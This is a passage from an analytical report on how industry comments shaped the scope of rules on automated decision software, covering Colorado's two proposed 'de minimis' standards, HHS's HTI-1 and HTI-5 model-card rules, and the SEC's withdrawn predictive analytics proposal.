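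The best-supported explanation for including assistance to human decisions in the definition is that the Council was interpreting a ban that already applied to human and automated decisions alike. When the Council adopted the rules, its members stressed that they were not creating new law. Businesses partly agreed. In February 2025, CalChamber's *Automated Decision Making Tools* (2025) acknowledged that companies can already be held responsible for algorithmic discrimination under the state's civil rights laws, which it described as "rights based and not technology specific". CalChamber was using existing law to argue against new legislation on automated decisions, so it would have been awkward for it to also argue that existing law stopped applying when a recruiter reviewed a tool's score.

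The Council's concessions fit this explanation well. It held firm on the definition, where narrower wording would have changed few employers' liability, and gave way on the separate record-keeping duty for vendors, where its claim to be restating the law was weakest. The concessions fit the cost explanation nearly as well, because the duties that looked newest were also likely to be among the most expensive. The record does not show which explanation is right, and the two may not have been separate in practice, since employers would save little by narrowing a definition that adds few new duties.

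## Colorado: two thresholds put to comment

In August 2026, Colorado's Attorney General published two tests for how much software must contribute to a decision before the state's ADMT law applies, and asked the public which one to adopt. New York City's regulator and California's privacy agency had each put a single definition out for comment and later revised it. Because Colorado published both tests together, readers can more easily see what commenters preferred and what the choice would change.

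### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's first law on the subject, the AI Act of 2024, applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. In an amendment to the bill, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) defined this broadly, as a factor that an AI system generates, that assists in making the decision, and that is "capable of altering the outcome". A credit score could therefore meet the definition even if it did not change the decision.

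The 2024 act never took effect. Its duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, but in 2025 the legislature postponed them to June 30, 2026, the date given in DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to address objections to the act. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) reports that legislators put several of the group's recommendations into a replacement, SB 26-189. Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

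The new law covers ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The software's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than negligible) factor in the decision, and it must also affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* calls this a higher bar than the 2024 test. It is higher in one respect, because an output now has to affect the outcome, not just be capable of affecting it. How much higher depends on the meaning of "de minimis", which the legislature left open. It allowed but did not require the Attorney General to clarify "materially influence".

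A bank must tell applicants if it uses covered software. If it refuses someone a loan, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the part the software played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person review the refusal. The law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and a firm gets 60 days' notice to fix a curable violation (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

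### Two meanings of "de minimis"

The Colorado Department of Law's draft regulations of August 11, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, did not define a de minimis factor. The department set out two candidate definitions in a separate document, its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A de minimis factor | Has "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome | Is "not a substantial factor" in the decision |
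| If other factors mattered more | That alone does not make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if they "played a significantly larger role" |
| Questions about the output | Did the decision-maker review it before deciding? Does the decision match it? Was the decision-maker's judgment independent of it? | Did it play a significantly smaller role than the other information? |
| Questions about other evidence | Did the decision-maker see the primary evidence, or only the output? | Did the decision-maker analyse other information, and was that information consistent with the outcome? |
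| Questions about the decision-maker | None | Does this person understand the subject, and have authority to make or change the decision? |

The second row has the most effect on which software is covered. Suppose a score accounts for 30% of a decision and the rest of the file for 70%. Standard 1 covers the software, because 30% is not trivial and the file's greater weight does not exempt the software. Under Standard 2, it may fall outside the law, because the file arguably played a significantly larger role. If the score and the file count equally, both standards cover the software.

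An example in the department's August draft shows how much the two standards differ. In it, an employer sends a notice telling a rejected job applicant that a software score counted equally with the score from each employee who interviewed her. If three employees interviewed her, the software supplied 25% of the total and people supplied 75%. The employer would have to send that notice under Standard 1 but might not have to under Standard 2, because the interviewers together played a much larger role than the software. The drafters evidently meant this as a case the law covers, so the example fits Standard 1 better.

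Standard 1 mostly concerns how the output affected the decision, while Standard 2 focuses more on the person who made it. Standard 2's questions about that person's understanding and authority resemble California's test for human involvement, which industry had held up as the model. Standard 2 is still broader than California's test because it also considers the weight given to the score. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, written by lawyers who represent employers, notes that the choice between the standards will determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

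### The presumption both standards share

Both standards contain the same rebuttable presumption, a starting assumption that holds unless the firm produces evidence against it. The law presumes that a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output materially influenced a decision if three things are true:

- The output concerns the individual.
- The decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, or somebody used it to screen the data that the decision-maker saw.
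- It is consistent with the outcome.

The first condition addresses an objection CCIA raised in July. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) expressed the concern that forecasting a need for 40 workers on a shift might count as "constraining" the decision about which workers get the shift. Such a forecast does not concern any individual, so it would not trigger the presumption.

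The presumption also addresses the lack of records that made New York's rule hard to enforce. A Colorado employer that calls a score one factor among several would need a record of its decision to rebut the presumption. But this helps only once the Attorney General starts asking questions, because a firm still makes the first judgment about whether the law applies to it, as in New York and California.

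The two standards differ in what evidence a firm can offer in rebuttal. Under Standard 1, it can show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output, or that the decision rested on another decisive factor, such as a minimum grade average, that the firm had documented beforehand and applied consistently. It can also offer "other persuasive evidence" of independent judgment. Under Standard 2, it can offer evidence that a qualified person with authority to decide reviewed substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with that information.

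Both lists have weak points. Under Standard 1, it counts in a firm's favour if the decision-maker never viewed the output. Suppose software removes 900 of 1,000 job applications and a recruiter reads the remaining 100. The employer could try to argue in its defence that she never saw the scores of the 900, although the presumption was plainly written to cover screening. Standard 2's list omits the most important question, how much the score mattered. That question is among the factors for deciding whether an output is de minimis, but a firm could establish everything on the rebuttal list even if the score heavily swayed its reviewer.

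Both standards exclude tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. They also count any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference. A program that condenses a loan file into a list of debts and payments would therefore be outside the law unless it added that the applicant seems unreliable. The exclusion also seems to cover a summary that offers no opinion but omits the applicant's explanation for a missed payment, even though such a summary could change the decision as much as a score would.

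### A loan officer who agrees with the score

Suppose a bank's software scores an applicant 41 out of 100 and recommends refusal. A loan officer reads the score, then goes through the full file, including income, debts and bank statements. She has the training and authority to approve the loan, but she agrees with the recommendation and refuses it.

The presumption applies under both standards. The score concerns the applicant, the officer reviewed it before deciding, and the refusal is consistent with it.

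Under Standard 1, the bank would struggle to rebut the presumption. The officer saw the primary evidence, which helps the bank, but she looked at the score first, recorded no judgment of her own beforehand, and reached the same result. The bank would need other evidence of independence, such as records showing that she often departs from the software's recommendations. It would have an easier case if it refused everyone whose debts exceeded a written limit and this applicant was over it.

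Under Standard 2, the bank can probably rebut the presumption by pointing to the officer's ordinary work. She analysed substantial information besides the score, that information supported a refusal, and she had the expertise and authority to decide. The Attorney General could still argue that the score weighed as much as everything else in the file, but would have to prove how the officer weighed them in her own mind.

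| How the bank uses the score | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses low scorers and nobody looks | Covered | Covered |
| An officer sees only the score and follows it | Covered | Covered |
| An officer reads the score, reviews the full file and agrees | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| An officer reviews the file, records a decision, then opens the score and finds that it matches | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

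The 2024 act would have covered the third row with little argument, since the score assisted the officer and could have altered the result.

The difference matters most when the score is wrong. If the software counted a debt that the applicant had already repaid, Standard 1 would let her ask what data the bank used, find the error and have it corrected. Under Standard 2, the Colorado law would not give her the right to find out what data the bank used or have it corrected, though federal credit law would still entitle her to a notice explaining the refusal. A job applicant facing the same kind of error would have fewer other legal protections.

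Standard 1 also gives the bank a reason to have officers decide before they open the score. This would protect applicants from a reviewer whose reading of the file is influenced by the score. It would also leave useful evidence, because if an officer writes "approve", opens the score and then refuses, the record shows what changed her mind. The drawback is that officers could not use the score to decide where to look more closely. Standard 2 usefully encourages thorough review of the file, and a clerk who just clicks "refuse" would not meet it. But it gives the bank no reason to control whether the officer sees the file or the score first.

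### What the commenters wanted

Business groups had asked for something like Standard 2 before either standard existed. The department invited informal comments until July 13. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for brokers, investment banks and asset managers, asked it to adopt a "meaningful human involvement standard" because the law did not define "non-de minimis". CCIA wanted a tighter threshold and pointed to the one in California's privacy rules.

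CCIA also proposed indicators for deciding when software matters. Some were close to what became Standard 2, such as whether a person has independent authority and whether other factors carry comparable weight. Another was whether removing the software's output would leave the result unchanged "in the substantial majority of cases". This test would exempt some influential tools. If a bank assesses 1,000 applicants and the score changes the result for 100 of them, the result is unchanged in 90% of cases, so those 100 people would get no notice.

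On the other side, EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), written with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, supported the law's definition of "materially influence" as it stood. The three groups focused on the list of consequential decisions, which they wanted the department to read broadly, and warned that a human "rubber stamp" should not exempt a decision. Their position was closer to Standard 1, but they did not endorse it, because they wrote in July, a month before the department published the two options. Both standards would cover decisions that a human rubber-stamps, but they differ on decisions that a human actually reviews.

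In September, the two business groups that had seen the standards favored the second. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, argued that Standard 1 would cover almost any output that a decision-maker looked at and happened to agree with. "Correlation between an ADMT output and a decision does not establish causation," Crenshaw wrote. The Chamber also wanted the department to presume that firms complied if they followed California's rules or Article 22 of the GDPR.

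SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) rejected Standard 1 and gave Standard 2 "directional" support while asking for changes. Standard 2 lets an output count as de minimis if other factors played a "significantly larger" role in the decision. The smallest change SIFMA requested, replacing "significantly larger" with "significant", would have had the largest effect. If a score supplied 70% of a decision and the file 30%, the file's role would arguably still be significant, so the score could count as de minimis even though it outweighed everything else combined.

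SIFMA also asked the department to recognise that software which sorts applications for human review does not materially influence the decision. This is persuasive if the software only sets the order in which staff open the files, but less so if it also flags problems for the reviewer. In the same letter, SIFMA asked that firms be allowed to deny human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card refusals, where it would be commercially unreasonable. The two requests are consistent, but together they would leave bank customers with little of the law's protection. Software would tend to fall outside the law when people reviewed the applications, and firms could refuse a customer's request for human review when they did not.

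### The October draft

The department had planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23 but issued it on October 6, 20 days before the public hearing. The most detailed account of the draft's scope provisions is in the US Chamber's next letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber reports that the department adopted Standard 2. It was a party to the dispute, but it had little reason to exaggerate its own success.

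According to Crenshaw, the new text also let a firm rebut the presumption by pointing to a hard cut-off that it applied consistently, a defence that had appeared only in Standard 1 in August. The department therefore took the narrower definition from Standard 2 and added one of the exceptions from the broader Standard 1. The definition still referred to a "significantly larger role", so the department had not accepted SIFMA's edit.

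The department also kept the presumption, including the condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. The Chamber wanted that condition removed, arguing that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software triggers the presumption "by design", so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

If the software and the loan officer each made the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree in 82% of cases even if the officer never saw the score. Both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. If she copied the score every time, they would agree in 100% of cases. A single match is therefore weak evidence that the score influenced her.

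But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence about whether the score influenced her, and the bank is the one party that has any. It can show how she worked and how often she disagrees with the software, while the applicant knows at most the score and the result. An agreement rate of 82% over 1,000 decisions would look very different from one of 100%, and only the bank can calculate it. The Chamber's complaint would be much stronger if a match made the bank liable or if the bank could not rebut the presumption, but Standard 2 makes rebutting it fairly easy.

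The condition can also exclude cases where software caused harm. If the software recommends refusal and the officer instead grants the loan at a much higher interest rate, the bank could argue that no presumption arises because the outcome does not match the recommendation. The recommendation may still be the reason for the higher rate.

The Chamber also asked the department to confirm that tools which apply fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" cut-off rules, are not covered ADMT because they exercise no discretion of their own. This could narrow the law considerably. New York's rule has a similar gap for points systems designed by a manager. A fixed rule is easier to explain than a machine-learning model, but it can be applied to wrong data just as easily, and an applicant rejected for a debt she never owed has the same need to correct the record in either case.

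### Why Standard 2?

The department gave the same three grounds for considering each standard: the wording of the law, interpretations of "de minimis" in Colorado law, and the comments it had received. These grounds therefore do not explain why it preferred one. Its formal explanation of the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), does not discuss either standard.

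The wording of the law favours Standard 1. "De minimis" ordinarily describes something too trivial to matter, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that the act does not count incidental, trivial and clerical uses. Standard 1 uses almost the same words. In the September letter, Crenshaw answers that the law also requires the output to affect the outcome, including by "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. That phrase does suggest more than a slight effect, but it belongs to the second of the law's two conditions. An output must meet both, so the phrase is a poor reason to make the first stricter.

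The law's history gives Standard 2 somewhat more support. Colorado replaced its 2024 act largely because of complaints about it, and the working group's test was meant to be harder to meet. But Standard 1 would still be narrower than the 2024 test, because it requires an actual effect. Standard 2 also brings back the phrase "substantial factor", which legislators removed when they could have kept it and redefined it in its everyday sense.

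Colorado case law might have persuaded the department, but its notice cites no cases, so readers cannot check. General legal usage could support part of Standard 2. In injury cases, American courts often describe a substantial factor as one that is more than trivial, so "not substantial" means much the same as "trivial". The opening sentences of the two standards would then mean nearly the same thing. Standard 2's next sentence, which helps the loan officer's bank most, says an output may be de minimis because other factors played a significantly larger role. The courts' usage does not support that sentence, because a factor can be far from trivial and still be smaller than another.

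The department may also have had practical reasons for the narrower test. Fewer firms would send notices in the first months, and the department would have less to defend if someone sued. The cost of compliance is harder to assess. The Chamber complained in October that the department had published no quantitative analysis of it, although anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis when the draft came out.

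The comments are the remaining explanation, and a likelier one here than for New York's definition. SIFMA asked for a human-involvement standard in July, the department offered one in August, SIFMA and the Chamber endorsed it in September, and the department adopted it in October, even though the wording of the law weighed against it. SIFMA wrote that the August draft included several of its recommendations. But the department kept the burden of proof on firms over both groups' objections. If the Attorney General instead had to prove influence in every case, Standard 2 would exempt far more software in practice.

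### The hearing, the deadline and the xAI lawsuit

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that, even after the change of standard, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed the Attorney General at the October 26 hearing to revise the rules again, over concerns about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply. Kara Williams of EPIC testified the same day that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay still called the proposed ADMT rules a positive step.

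The department has little time to reconsider. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* states that the office must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights before January 1, 2027. The rule on material influence is optional, so the department could leave the term undefined if the dispute threatened the deadline. Firms would then have to interpret "de minimis" for themselves. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* reads the law as taking effect on that date only if the Attorney General has finished the required rulemaking. If that is right, a delay would postpone applicants' rights as well as firms' duties, so the department has a strong reason to settle the text quickly.

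*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and that enforcement is suspended as a result. Colorado repealed that act a month later, so it is unclear how much of the case carries over to its replacement or how long the suspension will last. The department has continued as if the new law will apply on schedule. Its October draft kept the January 1 effective date, and on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still described that date as the compliance deadline. A pause in enforcement would not cancel a bank's duty to notify applicants, but it would remove the immediate penalty for failing to notify them.

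The department has also signalled that it will enforce the law lightly at first. According to the cover letter to the October draft, as Crenshaw quotes it, the Attorney General will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. The Chamber wanted a firm delay of at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, and SIFMA wanted enforcement to begin in January 2028. They have reason to want more than a promise, since the cover letter does not bind later decisions. Still, a bank can fairly safely assume that its loan officers' reviews are thorough enough to rebut the presumption, given the promise and the 60-day period for fixing violations.

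## Two federal rules: health software and investment analytics

Two federal agencies proposed rules on predictive software in 2023, and neither used a human-involvement test. The health department's rule, HTI-1, required makers of electronic health record software to disclose how their predictive tools work. The department finished the rule in eight months, but in October 2026, under a new administration, it issued another rule that removes that requirement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, proposed to stop firms from using analytics that put their profits ahead of their customers' interests, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

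Firms argued about how much technology the definitions covered and which company would be responsible for it. They had little reason to argue about how closely a human reviews a score, because both draft rules covered software that only advises a person.

### Whose predictions a record vendor must explain

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), in the health department, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programs. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A vendor that lost certification would lose most of its market.

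HTI-1 introduced the "predictive decision support intervention", a category that includes sepsis alerts and scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. The table compares the proposal, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023), with the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024). HHS released the final rule in December 2023 and published it in January 2024.

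| | Proposal, April 2023 | Final rule, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Role in decisions | Technology "intended to support" decision-making | Technology that "supports" decision-making |
| How it works | Derives relationships from "training or example data" | Derives relationships from "training data" |
| What it produces | Outputs "related to, but not limited to" prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis | An output that results in one of those five |
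| Tools the record vendor answers for | Any that its software "enables or interfaces with" | Those "supplied by" the vendor as part of its certified software |

The first three edits were small and did not all shift the definition's scope in the same direction. Dropping "intended to" made it harder for a vendor to avoid coverage by stating that nobody should rely on its score. Making the list of outputs exhaustive narrowed the definition slightly. Under both texts, a sepsis alert counted even if a doctor examined every patient and ignored most of the alerts.

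Both texts also excluded tools that were not trained on data. If a committee of nurses gives two points for age over 80 and three for a previous fall, the resulting score is not "predictive", much as a manager's points system falls outside New York's rule. HTI-1 set lighter disclosure duties for such tools, and only for those "actively presented" to users in their clinical work, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains. Those duties did not cover software that started an action without the user's knowledge. California's privacy agency did roughly the opposite, covering software that acts alone and exempting software that a person properly reviews. The rules differ because ONC wanted to inform clinicians who read a tool's alerts.

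The fourth edit mattered far more. Suppose a hospital's record system connects to ten predictive tools. The record vendor wrote four and bundles two from other companies, the hospital bought three separately, and its own data team built one. The proposal would have made the vendor responsible for all ten, but the final rule made it responsible only for the six it wrote or bundled. For the other four, the vendor only had to give the hospital a place to record the same information, and the rule didn't require anyone to supply it.

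Record vendors had objected that they could not vouch for software other companies wrote, and AI developers worried about giving away trade secrets. These complaints reinforced each other because some record vendors sell predictive tools of their own, so a start-up with a rival sepsis alert might have had to describe its design to a competitor. Hospitals stood to gain from a label on every tool they bought, but a hospital that built its own model would not have wanted its record vendor asking how it had done so.

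The vendors' objection was fair, and "supplied by" is a reasonable answer to it. ONC had few other options. Its certification rules bind companies that seek certification, and as DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes, the algorithm requirements apply only to certified software, not to healthcare software in general. "Interfaces with" would have let ONC reach outside developers through the one company it could regulate. Without that phrase, outside developers had no duties under the rule, and the hospital in the example had no label for the tools it probably knew least about.

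### The disclosures that survived in 2023

The label remained detailed despite the rule's narrower scope. Certified software had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool the vendor supplied. These included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, the data it was trained on, how it was validated, how well it performed and who would maintain it. The vendor also had to apply risk management to the tool and publish a summary of those practices. These duties began in January 2025.

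HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, just as New York set no minimum impact ratio. A hospital could therefore buy a poor tool with a complete label. The label was useful only if someone at the hospital read it and could reject the tool.

The same administration wrote the proposal and the final rule, so a change of government cannot explain the move from "interfaces with" to "supplied by". Comments are the most likely cause, with the limits on ONC's authority contributing. But HTI-1 did reflect that administration's policy. ONC tied it to President Biden's executive orders on racial equity and to the October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Vendors that still disliked the label then had a more receptive administration.

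### HTI-5 removes the label

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed removing the AI disclosures in its HTI-5 rule, and it took comments until February 27. The proposal would also have eliminated 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC, which now called the disclosures "model cards", cited two reasons for removing them: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports.

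The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39 unchanged. It ends the requirements for model cards and risk management (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Vendors must still meet these requirements until December 28.

A large majority of the comments on the label opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on AI in hospitals. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but answered that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

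ONC is probably right that clinicians rarely open the cards during care, but that is weak evidence that the cards aren't useful. Some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams. HTI-1 supports them, because it required access for "a limited set of identified users", who need not include clinicians treating patients. A better test would be whether hospitals had rejected, adjusted or monitored a tool more closely because of its card, but the cards had existed for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop them.

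Pointing to the FDA is an even weaker answer, because many decision-support tools in health record software fall outside the agency's review of medical devices. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the only remaining federal check, and it does not help a hospital whose sepsis alert performs equally poorly for all patients.

Nonalgorithmic also points to Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI helps contractors decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the overall approval rate to 84%. These figures became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They are rare evidence of how often trained reviewers disagree with a machine, which California's privacy agency never estimated and buyers of such software would want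 to know. They don't show that model cards worked, since the pilot's software is not part of a hospital's records and the cards would not have listed reversals.

The savings estimate is not much help in judging the label either. ONC estimated that the whole rule would save a net $108.1 million a year in perpetuity, worth about $1.55 billion today at a 7% discount rate. That total covers every criterion ONC removed or revised, with no separate figure for the model cards. It also focuses on developers' costs. Suppose a vendor spends 100 hours preparing a card that 500 hospitals can use. If each hospital instead spends two hours getting the same facts through its own contract, the work takes 1,000 hours at the hospitals' expense.

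### What comments could and could not change in HTI-5

HTI-5 helps separate the influence of comments from that of politics, because ONC dropped much of what it had proposed. It kept 20 of the 34 criteria it had wanted to eliminate, including core privacy and security requirements. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the result as significantly scaled back. ONC also postponed its changes to the rules against information blocking, the practice of obstructing access to health data. The agency therefore listened to comments on at least some subjects, but it still removed the model cards against the weight of the comments.

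The EHR Association (2026), which represents electronic health record vendors, welcomed the recommendations ONC had adopted and its decision to drop some proposals after the association raised concerns. Vendors did not want every requirement removed, and companies that have already built software to a standard may well prefer to keep it. The association's statement does not mention model cards, so it is poor evidence that vendors secured their deletion.

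According to the statement, some of its recommendations dated from "both before and during the rulemaking process". ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, also refers to suggestions received through "informal engagements". The White House orders that ONC cites called for deregulation in general and left agencies to pick what to cut, so someone had to choose the model cards. Vendors may have suggested them, or officials may have needed no suggestion, given the administration's position on AI. Because the comments did not favour removal, I think the change of administration best explains why the model cards were cut, and that any influence industry had came before the docket opened.

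### "Covered technology" and the spreadsheet

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule aimed at trading apps that learn what makes their customers trade. If a firm earns money on each trade, an app that tests thousands of alerts and keeps those that produce the most trading will benefit the firm and may harm the customer. The rule would have required firms to identify such conflicts of interest and "eliminate or neutralize" their effect, and disclosing them to customers would not have been enough. Firms would also have needed written policies and records, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC Proposes Rule Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023).

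The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) defined "covered technology" in two halves. The first half listed the kinds of tool, which included algorithms, models, correlation matrices and almost any other method of calculation or analysis. The second half limited these to tools that forecast or steer "investment-related behaviors or outcomes", or that a firm uses to optimise for them.

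Almost nothing in the first half depends on machine learning. A correlation matrix is a table of how closely different investments' prices move together, and an adviser can build one in Excel in a few minutes. DarrowEverett's *Danger, Does Not Compute* quotes the SEC's list of what it meant to capture, which runs from neural networks and large language models to "lookup tables". The release also gave the example of a spreadsheet that uses past returns to recommend how clients should divide their money. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rule to Address Use of AI* was therefore right to warn that "even simple Excel documents" might be covered.

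Whether that was a serious problem depends on what followed from being covered.

| Tool a firm uses with its customers | Covered technology? | What the firm would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| An app that learns which alerts produce more trades | Yes | Evaluate it, and remove the effect if it puts the firm first |
| A spreadsheet that ranks funds and favours those paying the firm more | Yes | The same |
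| A spreadsheet that projects a client's retirement savings from past returns | Yes | Evaluate it and find no conflict |
| A web page showing the client's current balance | No | Nothing |

Brokers and advisers had their best case in the third row. A firm with 2,000 such spreadsheets would have had to check them all, though most contained no conflict and nobody had suggested that they harmed clients. At an hour per check, that is about a year's work for one employee, and the firm would have had to repeat checks as staff changed the files. The SEC's best case is the second row. A firm could steer clients to expensive funds with a formula as easily as with a neural network, and a rule limited to machine learning would have given it a reason to use the formula.

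The commission could have narrowed the definition to tools that take the firm's own interest into account, but a firm would still have had to examine a spreadsheet to find out whether the definition covered it. A less burdensome option was to exempt simple tools unless they included a term for the firm's revenue. Staff can usually spot such a term quickly in a spreadsheet, but not in a large trained model.

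Industry mainly objected that the proposed rule was too broad. Callcott, Baris and Kleiman wrote in *SEC's New Rules on Use of Data Analytics* that its scope went well beyond what most observers would call predictive data analytics. AIMA, the hedge fund industry's association, expected "significant impacts" on advisers and brokers. ACA Global's *The SEC Targets Use of Predictive Data Analytics* reports that many industry groups had objected to the rule's reach by the time comments closed on October 10, 2023. By then, a coalition of trade associations had also asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal.

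The rule also had supporters, including Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The argument for it was that customers cannot protect themselves by reading a disclosure about software that adjusts to each of them and changes every week. The critics' case was much weaker for the trading app than for the spreadsheets, because existing duties to act in a client's best interest apply mainly to recommendations, and a firm can dispute whether a well-timed alert counts as a recommendation.

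### From proposal to withdrawal

The SEC issued the proposal by a vote of three to two, so two commissioners opposed it before anyone had commented. More than a year later, the commission had not adopted it. By mid-2024, under the same chair, its published agenda listed a new proposal on the subject instead of a final rule.

That change of plan is the best sign that the objections had an effect, because it came before the election, but a court ruling may also explain it. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's rules on private fund advisers. The SEC had based those rules partly on section 211(h) of the Investment Advisers Act, which the court held protected retail customers and did not extend to private funds. The analytics proposal relied on the same section for its rule on advisers and also covered private funds, so the commission would have had reason to rewrite that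 part even if no commenter had objected. Commenters had also raised doubts about the commission's authority, and the ruling may have made their letters more persuasive, though the letters did not cause the ruling.

The SEC had not issued a second proposal when the administration changed in January 2025. The two commissioners who had voted no were now part of the majority. On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the analytics rule and 13 other unfinished proposals. It said it did not intend to issue final rules on them and would issue a new proposal if it returned to any of the subjects.

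Comments and the court ruling probably explain why the broad definition never became law in 2023 or 2024, and the change of administration explains why nothing narrower replaced it. Had the election gone the other way, a second draft would most likely have defined covered technology more narrowly, as happened with most of the state and city definitions. Brokers and advisers instead ended up with no rule at all, which is hard to attribute to their letters.

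### Counting only finished rules

A study of only final rules would include HTI-1 and miss the SEC proposal. Final rules are much easier to study because they have a draft and a final text to compare, and the agency has to answer the major comments. The SEC withdrew 14 proposals in a single notice and did not have to explain what it thought of the letters about spreadsheets, so the reasons for the outcome that most favoured the commenters are the least documented.

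A study that leaves out abandoned rules can understate or overstate industry's influence. Suppose industry groups try to narrow 100 proposed rules. Agencies finish 70, narrowing 35 of them as requested, and abandon the other 30. A study of only the finished rules would put industry's success rate at 50%. If industry's opposition caused agencies to abandon all 30, the true rate is 65%. If a new administration would have dropped them regardless of the comments, it is 35%. Both figures assume, generously, that comments caused all 35 of the narrower rules. A study therefore needs to count the abandoned rules and establish why each was abandoned.

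The count also depends on its date. A researcher who looked at HTI-1 in 2024 would have recorded a partial win for vendors on scope and a win for transparency on the disclosures. By the end of 2026, the transparency win is gone. Between the two rules, the health department proposed HTI-2, and later withdrew the parts it had not finished. It cited comments, deregulation and new technology, according to a Covington article on LexBlog. Because the department gave all three reasons, a researcher cannot simply attribute the withdrawal to one of them.

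A sounder study would start with every proposal an agency published in a given period and follow each for a fixed number of years, through adoption, withdrawal or repeal. It could then compare proposals that industry fought with those it mostly ignored. If a new administration drops both kinds at the same rate, comments had little to do with it. The SEC's batch of 14 would not be enough, because financial firms had opposed most of them. The sample would need agencies where incoming officials also abandoned proposals that no industry had opposed, and cases such as the withdrawn federal proposal on reporting by frontier AI developers.

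Even that study would miss the rules that officials never proposed because they expected opposition. It would at least count losses that a study of final rules leaves out, such as that of Better Markets, whose letter supported a proposed rule that was never finalized.

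## What studies of rulemaking find about business influence

Researchers have compared comments with the resulting rules in hundreds of federal rulemakings, mostly on pollution and finance. Much of this work finds that the rules reflect the views of businesses more often than those of other commenters. This advantage seems to be largest before the public sees a draft, and its causes are less well understood than its size.

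### Comments and the final text

Marissa Golden's 1998 study, one of the earliest, covered eleven rules at three agencies and found little evidence that business had undue influence. Eleven dockets are few enough for one researcher to read closely, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest bias.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters, which suggests that firms do best when few people argue against them. But firms may also comment in large numbers when a draft has obvious flaws, which the agency might have corrected anyway.

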